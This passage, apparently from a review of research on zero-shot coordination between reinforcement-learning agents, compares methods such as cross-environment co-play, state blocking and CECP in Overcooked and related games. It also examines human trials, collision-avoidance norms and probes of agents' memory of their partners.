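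CEC agents lost a smaller share of their score than ordinary self-play agents when they changed partners. Ordinary self-play agents lost 80% in Counter Circuit, 86% in Coordination Ring and 95% in Forced Coordination, while CEC agents lost 37%, 14% and 28%. Varying the kitchen therefore did make separately trained agents much more compatible, as Jha and colleagues claimed. CEC agents scored low in Counter Circuit largely because they were mediocre at the cooking itself. Two copies of the same CEC agent earned only 82 points there, about half of what ordinary self-play agents earned with their copies.

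CEC may also save training time when there are many kitchens. One CEC run took just over 44 hours on Kang and colleagues' machines, while FCP took an average of 3 hours and 12 minutes per kitchen. At those rates, CEC takes less time than FCP for 14 or more kitchens.

### Giving the partner a reason to do something else

Kang and colleagues' own method, state-blocked coordination, makes partners follow different conventions without changing the kitchen:

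1. Pick one or more situations from earlier games and treat them as blocked.
2. Train a helper with copies of itself, telling it which situations are blocked and deducting points when it gets close to them.
3. Train the main agent in the ordinary game, half the time with its own copy and half the time with the helper. The main agent receives no information about the blocks.
4. Estimate how much each block lowers the helper's score, and gradually choose the most damaging blocks less often.

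The deduction in step 2 is

α Σ 1/(‖s′ − b‖ + ε),

where s′ is the new situation, the sum runs over the blocked situations b, α sets the size of the penalty, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Step 4 matters because a helper that cannot go near the plates will never serve soup, and the main agent would learn little from it.

If the helper would normally go clockwise but the block is on that route, it does better by going anticlockwise. The main agent then gets practice with a competent cook who follows the other convention, which E3T's half-random partners cannot provide. Like other-play, and unlike CEC, the method treats the two partners differently.

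State blocking had the highest cross-play score in every kitchen except Asymmetric Advantages, where ordinary self-play scored slightly higher. When Kang and colleagues removed the helper, the average over the five kitchens fell from 279 to 126, so most of the benefit came from these partners rather than the rest of the method. The published scores are probably somewhat too high, because Kang and colleagues used cross-play results to tune the penalty size and number of blocks separately for each kitchen.

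They also tested the method in a larger relative of the Dual Destination game. Four agents start in the centre of a five-by-five grid and earn the most when they stand on four different goals. There are 24 ways to assign the agents to the goals, and because all four start in the same place, no assignment has much advantage over the others. Self-play agents scored 990 with copies of themselves and 77 in cross-play. In cross-play, FCP agents scored 236 and agents with state-blocked training scored 957.

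Kang and colleagues left CEC out of this game because the method requires changes to the environment. The game would have been a revealing test of CEC. Its agents could have trained on random starting places and goals, where walking distance often favours one assignment. In the test layout, however, all 24 assignments tie, so the agents would have had to settle on one by watching each other.

### A game in which both agents must meet

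Zhang and colleagues tested CEC in a foraging game of this kind. Two agents move around a grid with two goals and earn a reward only when both reach the same goal and stay there. Zhang and colleagues kept some goal positions and some partners out of training so they could test CEC with new positions, new partners, or both.

All the methods did well with familiar partners and goal positions. Ordinary self-play and FCP agents failed when the goals moved. CEC agents handled new goal positions but scored lower with new partners. When the partner and the goals were both new, CEC agents earned about half as much as agents trained with Zhang and colleagues' method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP). Zhang and colleagues conclude that varied environments alone do not stop self-play agents from forming private conventions in this game.

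The result fits the earlier argument about meeting places, although Zhang and colleagues don't report which rules their agents learned. Poor state coverage could also lower scores with new partners, but that explanation is less convincing here than in Overcooked, where a partner can leave plates on counters or pots half-filled. This grid contains only two agents and two goals, so a new partner has fewer ways to create an unfamiliar situation.

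This is the clearest case so far of a convention that is general but not shared between training runs. The agents had learned to handle new goal positions but still disagreed about where to meet, which weakens the idea that enough variety will eventually make separate runs agree.

### How differently CEC agents behave in the same kitchen

Zhang and colleagues looked for similar splits in Overcooked. They showed the same situations to a group of agents, in effect CEC agents, that had trained separately across generated kitchens. In one situation, a cook stands in the bottom-left corner of Coordination Ring, holding an onion and facing up. Some agents preferred to go up, which starts a clockwise circuit, and others preferred to go right and travel anticlockwise, a split that the symmetry argument allows for.

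In another situation, a cook in Counter Circuit holds an onion just below the right-hand pot, facing left. Some agents turned to the pot, while others moved left, presumably towards the other pot. If so, they disagreed about which pot to fill, not just which way to walk. That fits poorly with Jha and colleagues' suggestion that CEC agents learn a general norm for dividing up the work.

These are two selected examples, but Zhang and colleagues also measured disagreement across all the situations in their recorded games. The table gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence for groups of eight agents, with the figure for the most similar pair in brackets. Higher numbers mean more disagreement. MEP (maximum entropy population) and CoMeDi are designed to encourage variety among training partners.

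| Group | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination | Asymmetric Advantages | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEC agents | 0.334 (0.131) | 0.245 (0.089) | 0.222 (0.093) | 0.308 (0.127) | 0.387 (0.151) | 0.299 (0.089) |
| FCP's partners | 0.377 (0.137) | 0.384 (0.152) | 0.261 (0.104) | 0.281 (0.112) | 0.242 (0.067) | 0.309 (0.067) |
| MEP's partners | 0.366 (0.136) | 0.409 (0.124) | 0.336 (0.120) | 0.200 (0.005) | 0.370 (0.069) | 0.336 (0.005) |
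| CoMeDi's partners | 0.493 (0.179) | 0.456 (0.169) | 0.467 (0.155) | 0.342 (0.088) | 0.389 (0.079) | 0.429 (0.079) |

Eight agents would have a divergence of 0.3 bits if, for example, they agreed completely in 70% of situations and split four against four in the rest. Real disagreement is likely to be more spread out.

The comparison with FCP's partners matters most because they are ordinary self-play specialists. If training in varied kitchens led separate runs to the same conventions, CEC agents should behave much more alike than the specialists do. Overall, the two groups were almost equally varied, at 0.299 for CEC agents and 0.309 for the specialists. CEC agents were more alike than the specialists in three kitchens, most clearly in Coordination Ring, and less alike in the other two.

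In Forced Coordination, Kang and colleagues found that specialists lost 95% of their score when they changed partners, while CEC agents lost only 28%. Yet in Zhang and colleagues' measurements, the CEC agents disagreed slightly more than the specialists. The comparison is rough because the two studies used separately trained agents, but it suggests that CEC agents cooperate with strangers in this kitchen because they can handle what a stranger does, not because they would do the same thing themselves. Gessler and colleagues' finding that practice from a wider range of positions nearly closed the gap in Forced Coordination also suggests this.

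The divergence figures include harmless disagreements as well as ones that lower the score, and they cover positions that some agents might never reach in their own games. Agents could share the few conventions that matter and still have a high average divergence. The splits in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit make this less likely, but a stronger test would measure how many points agents lose from each disagreement.

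### Training with a group that disagrees

Zhang and colleagues' method turns this disagreement into training material. It has two stages:

1. Train several agents separately by self-play across generated kitchens, exactly as in CEC, and save early, middle and late versions of each.
2. Freeze these agents and train a new one, the cooperator, with partners drawn from the group, in a new kitchen each episode.

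In the notation used earlier, the cooperator c maximises

E_{m,p}[S(p, c, m)].

This averages over both kitchens, as CEC does, and partners, as FCP does. The cooperator cannot do well by relying on one direction, because some of its partners will be going the other way.

The cooperator also learns to predict the next state of the game from what it has seen so far and its own next action. The next state depends partly on what the partner does, so predicting it well requires some expectation about the partner. When Zhang and colleagues removed this prediction task, cross-play scores fell clearly.

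Six agents served as training partners, and two were kept for testing. On average across the five standard kitchens, CECP agents scored significantly higher in cross-play than CEC agents and five kinds of specialist, even though the specialists had trained in those kitchens and the CECP agents had not. In 100 new generated kitchens, the specialists failed and CECP again beat CEC. This improves on Jha and colleagues' attempt to combine the two kinds of variety, in which noisy partners made CEC much worse.

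CECP's advantage over CEC can't be attributed to partner diversity alone, because CECP also adds the prediction exercise and uses far more training. Each agent trains for 3 billion steps, so one cooperator and its six partners need 21 billion, seven times as many as a single CEC agent. A CEC agent with the prediction exercise and the same total training would be a fairer comparison.

The cross-play test may also be easier than it looks. If several cooperators trained with the same six partners, they had a common source of habits, even with different seeds. The same applies to FCP agents that share a pool. Training each cooperator with a separate group of partners would show whether CECP agents can work together without this shared history.

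Even so, the method's success is indirect evidence that CEC agents do not all share the same norms. If the six partners had learned the same conventions, training an agent with them would have been much like training it with a copy of itself, apart from differences in skill between early and late versions.

### What a defender of the original claim can answer

The later simulations support part of Jha and colleagues' claim. CEC agents lose much less than ordinary self-play agents when they change partners, even in kitchens where they have never trained. But the simulations do not support the explanation that separate runs converge on the same norms. The runs evidently did not converge in the foraging game, and in Overcooked CEC agents behaved about as differently from one another as specialists did.

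A defender could reasonably reply that the foraging game is an unusually harsh test, because it seems to offer little reason to prefer one goal to the other, and the theory predicts that variety won't help when several rules earn the same reward. Real tasks are usually less balanced. One pot is nearer, or one cook is already carrying a plate, and good rules can use such differences. But this reply narrows the general claim to a conditional one, that varied training produces shared conventions when the scenarios favour one convention over the others. Even ordinary test kitchens such as Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring contain enough ties between conventions that agents from different training runs disagree.

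Another possible reply is that the norms are broader than a shared preference for one direction. Jha and colleagues had in mind habits such as avoiding collisions and taking on whatever job needs doing. Two agents that prefer opposite directions can both be good at getting out of the way. But such a habit closely resembles the ability to cope with many situations, and no simulation so far has separated the two. An agent that yields to any partner would cooperate well with strangers even if no other agent had learned to yield.

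The best argument for CEC may be that its successor, CECP, depends on it. CECP's partners can cook in thousands of kitchens only because they trained in varied ones, whereas FCP's specialists were useless when the equipment moved. Training in varied scenarios seems to be a good way to produce agents competent enough to be worth cooperating with, but they still work more reliably with partners who do things differently if they meet some during training.

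## Play with human partners

Two agents that have never played together usually still share things like a learning method, a reward and perhaps the same training kitchens. A person shares none of this with an agent. People also differ widely in skill, and they bring habits from outside the game, such as which side of a corridor to keep to. Kang and colleagues found that agents generally scored lower with people than with other agents, and attributed this to differences in their participants' experience with Overcooked.

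Researchers often replace human partners with a cheaper substitute, a model that imitates recorded human play. The models in Zhang and colleagues' tests learned from only three to five recorded games per kitchen, so they could reflect the habits of only a few people. They also had no memory, so they couldn't learn about their partner during a game, as a person could.

### Scores in the CEC trial

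Jha and colleagues recruited 80 people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Forty played in Counter Circuit and 40 in Coordination Ring, which the researchers considered the two hardest of the standard kitchens. Each person played several 200-step rounds with agents trained by the different methods, in random order. The specialists (self-play, FCP and E3T) had trained in the kitchen where they played, but the CEC agents had not.

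CEC agents scored significantly higher with people than FCP agents did (p < 0.001), but lower than E3T agents, whose training partner acted at random about half the time. Beating FCP is a good result for an agent in an unfamiliar kitchen with an unfamiliar partner, and it is consistent with the simulations in which CEC agents coped well with new partners.

Jha and colleagues offer two reasons why E3T did better. CEC agents may adapt to people even when they play badly, and E3T agents had trained in the test kitchen. The second reason can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuned CEC agents had also trained there and still did worse than E3T. CEC agents may also cook more slowly, as they did in Counter Circuit in Kang and colleagues' rerun.

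Participants also played with self-play and FCP agents that had trained in a different kitchen. These agents could not handle the new layout, and participants rated them the most frustrating partners. Varied training therefore clearly benefits people whose kitchen the agent has never seen, whether or not the training teaches norms.

### What the ratings add

After each round, participants rated the agent on seven qualities: whether it adapted to them, acted consistently, seemed human-like, got in their way, was frustrating, was enjoyable to play with and coordinated well. On average, they rated CEC agents the most adaptive, consistent and enjoyable, the best at coordinating and the least frustrating. So people seemed to prefer CEC agents to E3T agents, even though they scored fewer points with CEC agents.

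The statistical support for this preference is limited. Jha and colleagues report significance tests of the ratings only for the fine-tuned agents, which people rated above both FCP (p < 0.01) and E3T (p < 0.01, t = 3.12). These agents had extra practice in the test kitchen, so their ratings cannot be credited to varied training alone. For the original CEC agents, the preference over E3T is based on a comparison of averages.

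Jha and colleagues also report a Cronbach's alpha of about 0.874, a measure of how closely the answers to a questionnaire go together. If k questions have an average correlation of r, then roughly

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With seven questions, an alpha of 0.874 implies an average correlation of about 0.5 between answers. Jha and colleagues take this as a reason to trust the ratings. But the answers would also correlate if people who liked an agent rated it highly on everything, so high ratings on all seven questions are not seven separate pieces of evidence.

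Higher scores also don't always come with higher ratings. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) describes a trial with 119 people in which a new agent scored significantly higher than both agents it was compared with. The paper reports advantages in perceived trust and fluency over only one of them.

A score measures how much soup a pair made, but not whether the agent cooperated or did most of the work itself. People's ratings of the agent suggest whether they would want to work with it again. Ratings are less reliable evidence of how the agent behaves, because one that often waits may seem to be adapting even if it responds to every partner the same way.

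### Adding varied partners

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar trial of CECP, which trains an agent across varied kitchens with a group of different partners. They randomly assigned 73 people to Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. Each person played one 200-step round with an agent trained by each of six methods: CECP, CEC, FCP, MEP, CoMeDi and PACE, which rewards an agent for identifying its partner. For each round, the program picked one of eight agents trained separately by that method.

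CECP agents scored significantly higher on average than agents from each of the other methods, including specialists that had trained in the test kitchen. People also rated the CECP agents more adaptive, less frustrating and less likely to get in the way. Zhang and colleagues collected these ratings with the same seven questions that Jha and colleagues used.

This result complicates the case for norms, because CECP agents were more adaptable than CEC agents and better at staying out of the way, the qualities that Jha and colleagues had singled out. Training with different partners should have added little if varied kitchens had already taught CEC agents everything they needed to know about sharing a kitchen. As in the simulations, however, varied partners may not account for all of the improvement. The trial also left out E3T, the method that outscored CEC, so it is unclear whether CECP would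 have beaten it.

Both trials used the same two kitchens, each with a route around a central counter. Cooks often meet head-on there, so getting out of the way probably matters more than in Forced Coordination, where a barrier keeps them apart. Results from these kitchens provide little evidence about whether agents have learned to hand things over or divide up the work.

The rounds were also short. A pair can make only a few soups in 200 steps, so one blocked doorway or misplaced plate can noticeably change the score. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) instead used four-minute rounds of 2,400 steps, partly to reduce this randomness and partly to see how well agents adapted during a game.

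A short round with an unfamiliar agent is a reasonable test of a first meeting, but it leaves little time for a person and an agent to develop their own convention. Longer play might favour a different method. Jha and colleagues also recruited only fluent English speakers, and they acknowledge that cultural habits could have affected how people played and how they rated the agents. People elsewhere might not share a convention that works with these participants.

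### Getting out of the way

When Jha and colleagues played with the agents, they noticed that CEC agents were much better at avoiding collisions and getting out of the player's way, even when this might lower the score. In the trial, CEC agents had the fewest collisions with people on average. Jha and colleagues hypothesise that the agents learned a general norm of avoiding collisions, which helps them in many kitchens and with many partners. On their project page, they present this hypothesis as a finding.

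The idea is plausible because CEC agents mostly practiced not blocking each other in the generated kitchens, which is useful almost anywhere. But a low collision count could have other causes.

CEC agents may have had few collisions because they were cautious in general. An agent that keeps its distance from everyone will rarely collide, but it will probably also make less soup because it spends time waiting or taking longer routes. CEC agents did have fewer collisions and lower scores than E3T agents. They can't have been extremely cautious, since they still outscored FCP agents, but moderate caution could explain both differences.

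Collision counts also depend on how often two cooks come close to each other. Suppose one agent has 20 close encounters with a person and collides in four of them, while another has five and collides in two. The second agent has fewer collisions but is worse at avoiding them, colliding in 40% of encounters rather than 20%. Dividing collisions by close encounters would help separate skill at passing from a habit of staying away.

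Another possibility is that the agents have learned a sensible response to anything that moves unpredictably. They might give way to a person for the same reason they would give way to a cart rolling at random. This would be a useful general skill, but it wouldn't depend on the other cook following any rule.

Zhang and colleagues observed something like this in a CECP agent. In one situation in Cramped Room, with a partner to its right, the agent was more likely to move left, away from the partner, if the partner was poorly trained than if it was well trained. The agent seems to have given more space to a partner whose behaviour was harder to anticipate. This is a single selected example, and unlike CEC agents, this agent had practised with partners of different abilities.

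These explanations make different predictions. A cautious agent should keep away even from a stationary partner. An agent that responds to unpredictability should give more room to an erratic partner than to a steady one, whether or not the partner can cook. A norm about giving way should also determine who gives way. For example, a cook with empty hands might yield to one carrying soup, and agents from separate training runs should follow the same rule. Collision averages from two kitchens are not enough to distinguish these patterns.

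### Few collisions without varied kitchens

Kang and colleagues' trial of state blocking is the best available test of whether varied scenarios are needed to produce this behaviour. Their agents trained with varied partners but in only one kitchen at a time. Forty people each played 35 one-minute rounds, one with each of seven methods, apparently including CEC, in each of the five standard kitchens.

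Kang and colleagues balanced the order of the rounds and did not tell participants which method they were playing with. State-blocked agents scored highest in all five kitchens and had the fewest collisions per delivery. Participants also rated them highest on the statement "The AI partner and I coordinated well as a team".

An agent can therefore learn to stay out of people's way without training in varied kitchens. CEC agents may still have learned this from variety, but a low collision count isn't a distinctive sign of cross-environment training. The two studies also measured collisions differently, with Jha and colleagues comparing average numbers of collisions and Kang and colleagues dividing blocked moves by soups delivered.

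Dividing by deliveries prevents an agent from looking good just because it stays in a corner, but it also rewards fast cooking. Kang and colleagues published these average counts per round for six of the methods:

| | Self-play | FCP | MEP | E3T | GAMMA | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Items passed | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
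| Items received | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

GAMMA trains an agent with partners drawn from a model of many playing styles. Part of state blocking's advantage in collisions per delivery may come from its higher number of deliveries. If a state-blocked agent and an FCP agent each bumped into people three times a round, the first would have about 1.0 collisions per delivery and the second about 2.1.

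Kang and colleagues conclude that state-blocked agents pass and receive items much more than the other agents. The table supports this better for receiving than for passing, since FCP agents passed slightly more items and GAMMA agents passed just as many. In one recorded game in Counter Circuit, a person passed an ingredient to a self-play agent, which collided with the person and kept working alone. In the same situation, a state-blocked agent took the ingredient and completed the delivery. Responding to an offer is better evidence of cooperation than a low collision count, because an agent could avoid collisions just by keeping its distance, but it would then miss the offer.

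### Deciding who goes first

In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked more directly at how people decide who should give way. They had 96 people play a game in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approach the same crossing. Each player could only speed up, slow down or keep the same speed, and a typical game lasted about six seconds. Players started with 50 points and lost some by changing speed. The first to cross gained another 50. If they collided, the pedestrian's score for the game was −150 and the vehicle's was −100.

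Unlike two cooks who share every reward, these players have partly conflicting interests, since both would like to go first but neither wants a collision. Social norms in Bicchieri's sense apply to games of this kind. Yang and colleagues looked for norms by comparing successful and unsuccessful games among 3,456 played between people, and they identified three principles:

- **Outcome predictability.** In good games, it soon becomes clear who will go first. A neural network estimated the chances that the pedestrian would go first, the vehicle would go first or they would collide. The researchers measured uncertainty by the entropy of these chances, which is 0 bits when one outcome is certain and about 1.58 when all three are equally likely.
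- **Value alignment.** One player presses on while the other gives way. The researchers used the players' movements to assign each an angle between 0° for complete self-interest and 90° for complete altruism. In good games the two angles added up to about 90°, while the sum was lower if both rushed and higher if both held back.
- **Advantage awareness.** The player who starts closer or faster tends to go first. When neither has such an advantage, the vehicle goes first more often, perhaps because a collision costs the pedestrian more.

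Advantage awareness resembles the rule "take the nearest goal". Both rules use a difference between the players to settle a choice that would otherwise be arbitrary. When Yang and colleagues had agents play with copies of themselves, those that lacked this principle scored lower, because identical agents need some way to take different roles. People, then, do seem to use conventions of the sort that varied training might discover. (The study inferred these principles from behaviour and scores. It did not establish whether people thought that others *ought* to follow them, which Bicchieri's definition would require.)

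Yang and colleagues then added the principles to the instructions for several language models. The models were too slow to play in real time, so the researchers trained small networks to copy one model's decisions under four sets of instructions. Twenty-four new participants played with these networks. Pairs whose network copied the model given the three principles earned almost four times as many points as pairs whose network copied the model given a plain description of the task, and 43% more than pairs of people in the original experiment.

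Simple caution can also produce few collisions and good joint scores with people, which makes it a serious alternative to the norm that Jha and colleagues proposed. One of the other networks in the trial imitated a model that the researchers had instructed to put avoiding collisions ahead of going first. Pairs with the principled agent scored only 12% more than pairs with this cautious one, which implies that the cautious agent's pairs scored about 28% more than pairs of people. In tests against recorded human play, cautious models avoided collisions but yielded too often.

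### Rewarding the norm directly

In a supplementary experiment, Yang and colleagues tested whether agents would learn the same principles through reinforcement learning. They trained two agents, starting both from a network that imitated people and having both practise against a variety of opponents. One earned rewards for its own progress and score. The other also earned a reward when the two players' combined prospects improved, and lost reward if the outcome stayed uncertain for too long or the two angles did not add up to 90°.

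The agent rewarded only for the task did not learn to coordinate in this way. Its estimated probability of a collision levelled off at about 0.15, compared with 0.05 for the agent with extra rewards. The sum of the angles settled at 75°, which indicates that it tended to push ahead. In games against a range of other programs, the agent with extra rewards had the highest individual and combined scores. The agent rewarded only for the task also scored fairly well, but its opponents did worse.

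Yang and colleagues conclude that task rewards are not enough to produce socially coordinated behaviour. Their comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the norms, because the agent with norm rewards also had twice the penalty for collision risk (0.030 instead of 0.015) and a smaller reward for moving forward. The researchers rewarded this agent for improving its angles and uncertainty, so it is unsurprising that both improved. Neither agent played with people, as the human trial tested only the networks that copied a language model.

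The experiment also differs from cross-environment training in two ways that limit its relevance to Jha and colleagues' claim. First, the other player's score did not affect the reward of the agent trained only on the task, so pushing ahead could be a sensible strategy for it. In Overcooked, an agent that blocks its partner also lowers its own score. Second, Yang and colleagues varied the opponents but studied only one type of crossing, with modest differences in starting position and speed. They did not test whether practising in many different kinds of encounter would teach an agent to take turns or to recognise who had the advantage.

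## What the agents' internal states show

Jha and colleagues give two different explanations of why CEC agents do well with new partners. Their main one is that the agents learn general norms, which would let them coordinate without learning anything about each other, as two strangers do when both keep right. In an appendix, they also argue that success with partners from other methods shows the agents are "truly learning how to adapt rather than follow a single strategy". An agent that adapts doesn't need to share its partner's habits beforehand, just as a cook can watch a stranger for a minute and then follow the stranger's habits.

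An agent that learns about its partner during a game should improve as it plays, like the Bobs who had to learn Alice's code, and end up acting differently with different partners. Its memory of a game with a clockwise partner should also come to differ from its memory of a game with an anticlockwise one, in a way that affects what it does next. An agent that relies on a shared rule should do well from the start and act the same way with everyone, so it has no need to remember whether its partner is clockwise or anticlockwise.

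Some adaptation doesn't require memory. An agent can step aside for a cook who is in the way just by seeing the cook. This makes scores with new partners hard to interpret, which is one reason to examine the agents' internal states.

### Reading an agent's memory

A simple neural network chooses each action from what the agent can see at that moment. A recurrent network also carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next:

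h_t = f(h_{t−1}, o_t).

Here o_t is what the agent sees at step t, and h_t is the updated hidden state. Training adjusts f, so the agent learns what to remember. A CEC agent's hidden state has 256 numbers and resets at the start of every episode, so anything the agent remembers about its partner must come from the current game.

Researchers can't read a partner's habits directly from the 256 numbers in an agent's hidden state, so they often use a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and uses the total to guess some fact about the game. Suppose researchers record the hidden state in many games, half with a fast partner and half with a slow one. They fit the weights on most of the games and test the probe on the rest. If the probe tells fast partners from slow ones correctly in 90% of those games, when guessing would give 50%, the hidden state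 contains information about the partner's speed.

The agent may not be using information about its partner's speed, though. If it stores only the number of soups the pair has delivered, a probe could still roughly estimate the partner's speed from that number.

### CEC without memory

Jha and colleagues trained a version of CEC without the recurrent part, so its agents had no memory. In the Dual Destination game, the ordinary CEC agents reached the maximum reward after 300 million steps, while the memoryless agents failed to earn a positive one. Given the game's rewards, the memoryless agents must have spent less than a third of their steps on different green squares. Jha and colleagues say agents without memory also failed to converge or adapt effectively in Overcooked.

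This shows that memory mattered for learning the game, but it is little evidence about adapting to partners. The published curves come from training, when each agent played with a copy of itself, so the memoryless agents had failed before they met a stranger. The task they failed also doesn't seem to require memory in principle, because both agents can see the whole grid and a rule such as "choose the assignment with the shorter total walk" depends only on where everyone is now. More likely, the rule was hard to learn without a recurrent network, though the experiment doesn't show why.

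Memory isn't always necessary for playing with strangers, as Gessler and colleagues found with state-augmented agents in Forced Coordination. A more direct test would be to wipe a trained CEC agent's memory halfway through a game, or replace it with the memory from a game with a different partner. If the agent still cooperated just as well, it probably wasn't relying on what it had learned about its partner.

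### Agents that have a memory but don't use it

A recurrent network can also act without using its memory. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) had four agents play a game in which each chooses an action and predicts the others' actions. All four receive a reward for accurate predictions. Each agent can see what its two neighbours did on the previous step, so the game seems to require watching the others and remembering what they do.

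Recurrent agents scored 9.97, but agents with neither memory nor any view of the game scored 9.23. Such an agent can succeed if everyone settles on one action and always takes it, because the others' actions are then predictable without watching them. The recurrent agents' actions also depended very little on their memory or on what they saw. When Tessera and colleagues replaced two of the four agents with programs that followed fixed rules, scores for every type of agent fell below 5.

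They then trained new agents alongside two programs that repeated a cycle of actions, starting from a random point each time, so no prior convention could work with these partners. This time the recurrent agents learned to use their memory and did well, while the memoryless agents did worse. So the same kind of network can either rely on a convention or learn about its partners, depending on what training rewards.

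A CEC agent trains only with a copy of itself, so it has little reason to remember what kind of partner it has. It may have other uses for its memory because the kitchen changes.

### Learning what a partner is good at

In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) gave agents a much stronger reason to remember their partners. They divided the work in Overcooked into preparing ingredients and serving soup, and trained a recurrent agent with partners who were fast at one job, both or neither. A partner's speed at each job depended on how long it had to wait between actions, from one to nine steps. The agent could also tell its partner which job to do at any time. It was rewarded only for making soup, with no separate training objective for modelling its partner.

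Mon-Williams and colleagues tested the agent in five small kitchens, mostly with combinations of speeds it had not met in training. They compared it with three controls:

- an agent without memory
- a recurrent agent that had trained with only one partner
- a recurrent agent that had trained with varied partners but could not tell them what to do

The main agent made more soup than the memoryless agent or the agent trained with one partner, and was better at giving partners the job that suited them. At the start of a game, linear probes could not predict the partner's speed from the agent's memory. The probes became more accurate as the game went on, and were most accurate for the main agent. They were least accurate for the agent that could not direct its partner, even though it had trained with just as many kinds of partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that agents learn to represent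 a partner's abilities when they can influence what the partner does.

The comparison between conditions supports this better than the probes' accuracy alone. Accuracy also rose for the agent trained with only one partner, even though that agent had never needed to tell fast partners from slow ones. Its memory probably tracked something else that depends on speed, such as how far the cooking had progressed. Some of the information in the main agent's memory could also be such a by-product. The probes also had an easier task than the agent, because they trained on 16 games with each partner and were tested on four more with the same partner.

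Switching the partner in the middle of a game provides better evidence that the agent uses what it remembers. Halfway through each 600-step game, a partner that was fast at preparing ingredients became fast at serving instead. Soup production recovered after the switch in all three kitchens tested. The agent mostly told its partner to prepare ingredients before the switch and to serve after it. The agent's hidden state also moved towards the pattern seen in games where the partner had been a fast server throughout. A fixed rule for dividing the work would not have produced this change. However, half of the agent's training games had included such a switch at an unpredictable time.

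In another experiment, the agents could sense only their own position, the direction they faced and what they were holding. Their partners acted at random anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time. Recurrent agents trained with varied partners averaged 9.43 soups, compared with 5.8 for recurrent agents trained with one partner and 1.08 for memoryless agents. The memoryless agents' low score is unsurprising because an agent that can't see the kitchen needs memory to keep track of its own work. The gap between the two recurrent groups is more interesting, though the agents trained with varied partners may simply have learned a routine that works with both good and bad partners.

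These results depend on the agent's speed: when it was faster, it learned to ignore its partner's abilities, and when it was slower, it struggled to learn the task. The partners also obeyed every instruction and differed only in speed. The study therefore shows that agents can learn who is good at what, but not that they can learn a partner's conventions, such as which way to go round the kitchen. The agent had a reason to learn about its partners because they varied and it could direct them. A CEC agent has neither varied partners nor the power to direct them in training.

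### What CECP agents learn about their partners

Zhang and colleagues compared the memory of a CEC agent with that of an agent trained by CECP, their method that varies both kitchens and partners. They used a linear classifier to predict from an agent's memory whether its partner was at an early stage of training, at a middle stage or fully trained. The classifier did better than chance throughout the game and improved over time with the CECP agent's memory, but not with the CEC agent's.

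This is the most direct evidence available on whether CEC agents infer what their partners are like, and it suggests that they don't track a partner's skill. However, Zhang and colleagues show only one example of each kind of agent, and they didn't test whether the CEC agent's internal state held other information, such as which way its partner was going. As with CECP's higher scores, the difference could come from the varied partners or from predicting the game's next state.

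Zhang and colleagues compared the partner's current position with its position in the agent's predicted next state. This showed whether the agent expected its partner to move up, down, left or right, or stay put. These expectations were right more often than chance, for people as well as for other agents, and were more accurate for people who scored higher. But an agent could beat chance without knowing anything about its particular partner, just by knowing how cooks usually behave. For example, most cooks holding an onion will head for a pot.

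When Zhang and colleagues applied the same classifier to games with people, its classifications loosely matched how experienced the players said they were. On average, the players it classified as fully trained partners reported the most experience with Overcooked.

They also checked whether CECP agents acted on what they had learned about a partner's skill. They collected 8,000 games, picked out situations that had come up more than ten times with partners at every stage, and measured the mutual information between the agent's action and the partner's stage. This measures how much knowing one tells you about the other. In situation s it is

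I = ⅓ Σ_z KL(π(a | s, z) ‖ π̄(a | s)),

where z is the partner's stage, π(a | s, z) gives the probability of each action with partners at that stage, π̄ is the average over the three stages, and KL is a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The result is zero if the agent acts the same way with every partner. The formula is equivalent to the Jensen-Shannon divergence, but instead of comparing different agents, it compares one agent's behaviour with different partners.

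Suppose an agent holding an onion puts it in the nearest pot 80% of the time with fully trained partners, 50% with half-trained ones and 20% with beginners, and otherwise walks to another pot. The mutual information between the agent's choice of pot and its partner's training stage is then about 0.19 bits. Identifying which of the three stages a partner was at would take 1.58 bits.

For each of the eight CECP agents in each of the five standard kitchens, the average was significantly higher than when Zhang and colleagues shuffled the partners' labels (p < 0.001). They compared actions in the same visible situation, so the differences must have come from the agents' memory. That memory might not have been about the partner's skill itself. For example, the same situation may tend to arise later in a game with a beginner, and an agent might act differently near the end of a game.

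One of their examples does look like a sensible response to skill. In Coordination Ring, the agent holds an onion. The upper pot has two onions, and the closer, right-hand pot has one. With a well-trained partner, the agent usually puts its onion in the closer pot, apparently relying on the partner to add another. With a beginner, it is more likely to walk to the upper pot and add the third onion, which guarantees that at least one soup starts cooking.

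Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' memory captures a partner's broad skill but not that particular partner's specific intentions. For example, a CECP agent's memory may reflect that its partner is a good cook but not which way that partner prefers to go.

### Finding out what a partner can do

Ni and colleagues built the ability to recognise a partner's habits into their agent. They grouped ten training partners by how well they played together, and trained a specialist to work with each group. During a game, the agent predicts what its partner is about to do, such as picking up an onion, and switches to the specialist for the group that the partner most resembles. The agent matched or outperformed a single agent trained with all ten partners in six of seven kitchens, and in all seven when the cooks had a restricted view. Removing the switching lowered scores.

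Their agent identifies how its partner behaves and fits in. But some partners could do something better if the agent took the lead. *ConventionPlay* describes a way to train agents for this:

1. Train a population by self-play, in which each agent follows one convention, and sort them into conventions using their scores with each other.
2. Train a second population of adaptable agents. Each one practises with partners from at least two of the conventions, but never all of them.
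3. Train the final agent with partners from both populations.

At first, the final agent can't tell whether a partner is unable to use another convention or just hasn't been prompted to. It therefore has a reason to try a better convention and see whether the partner follows.

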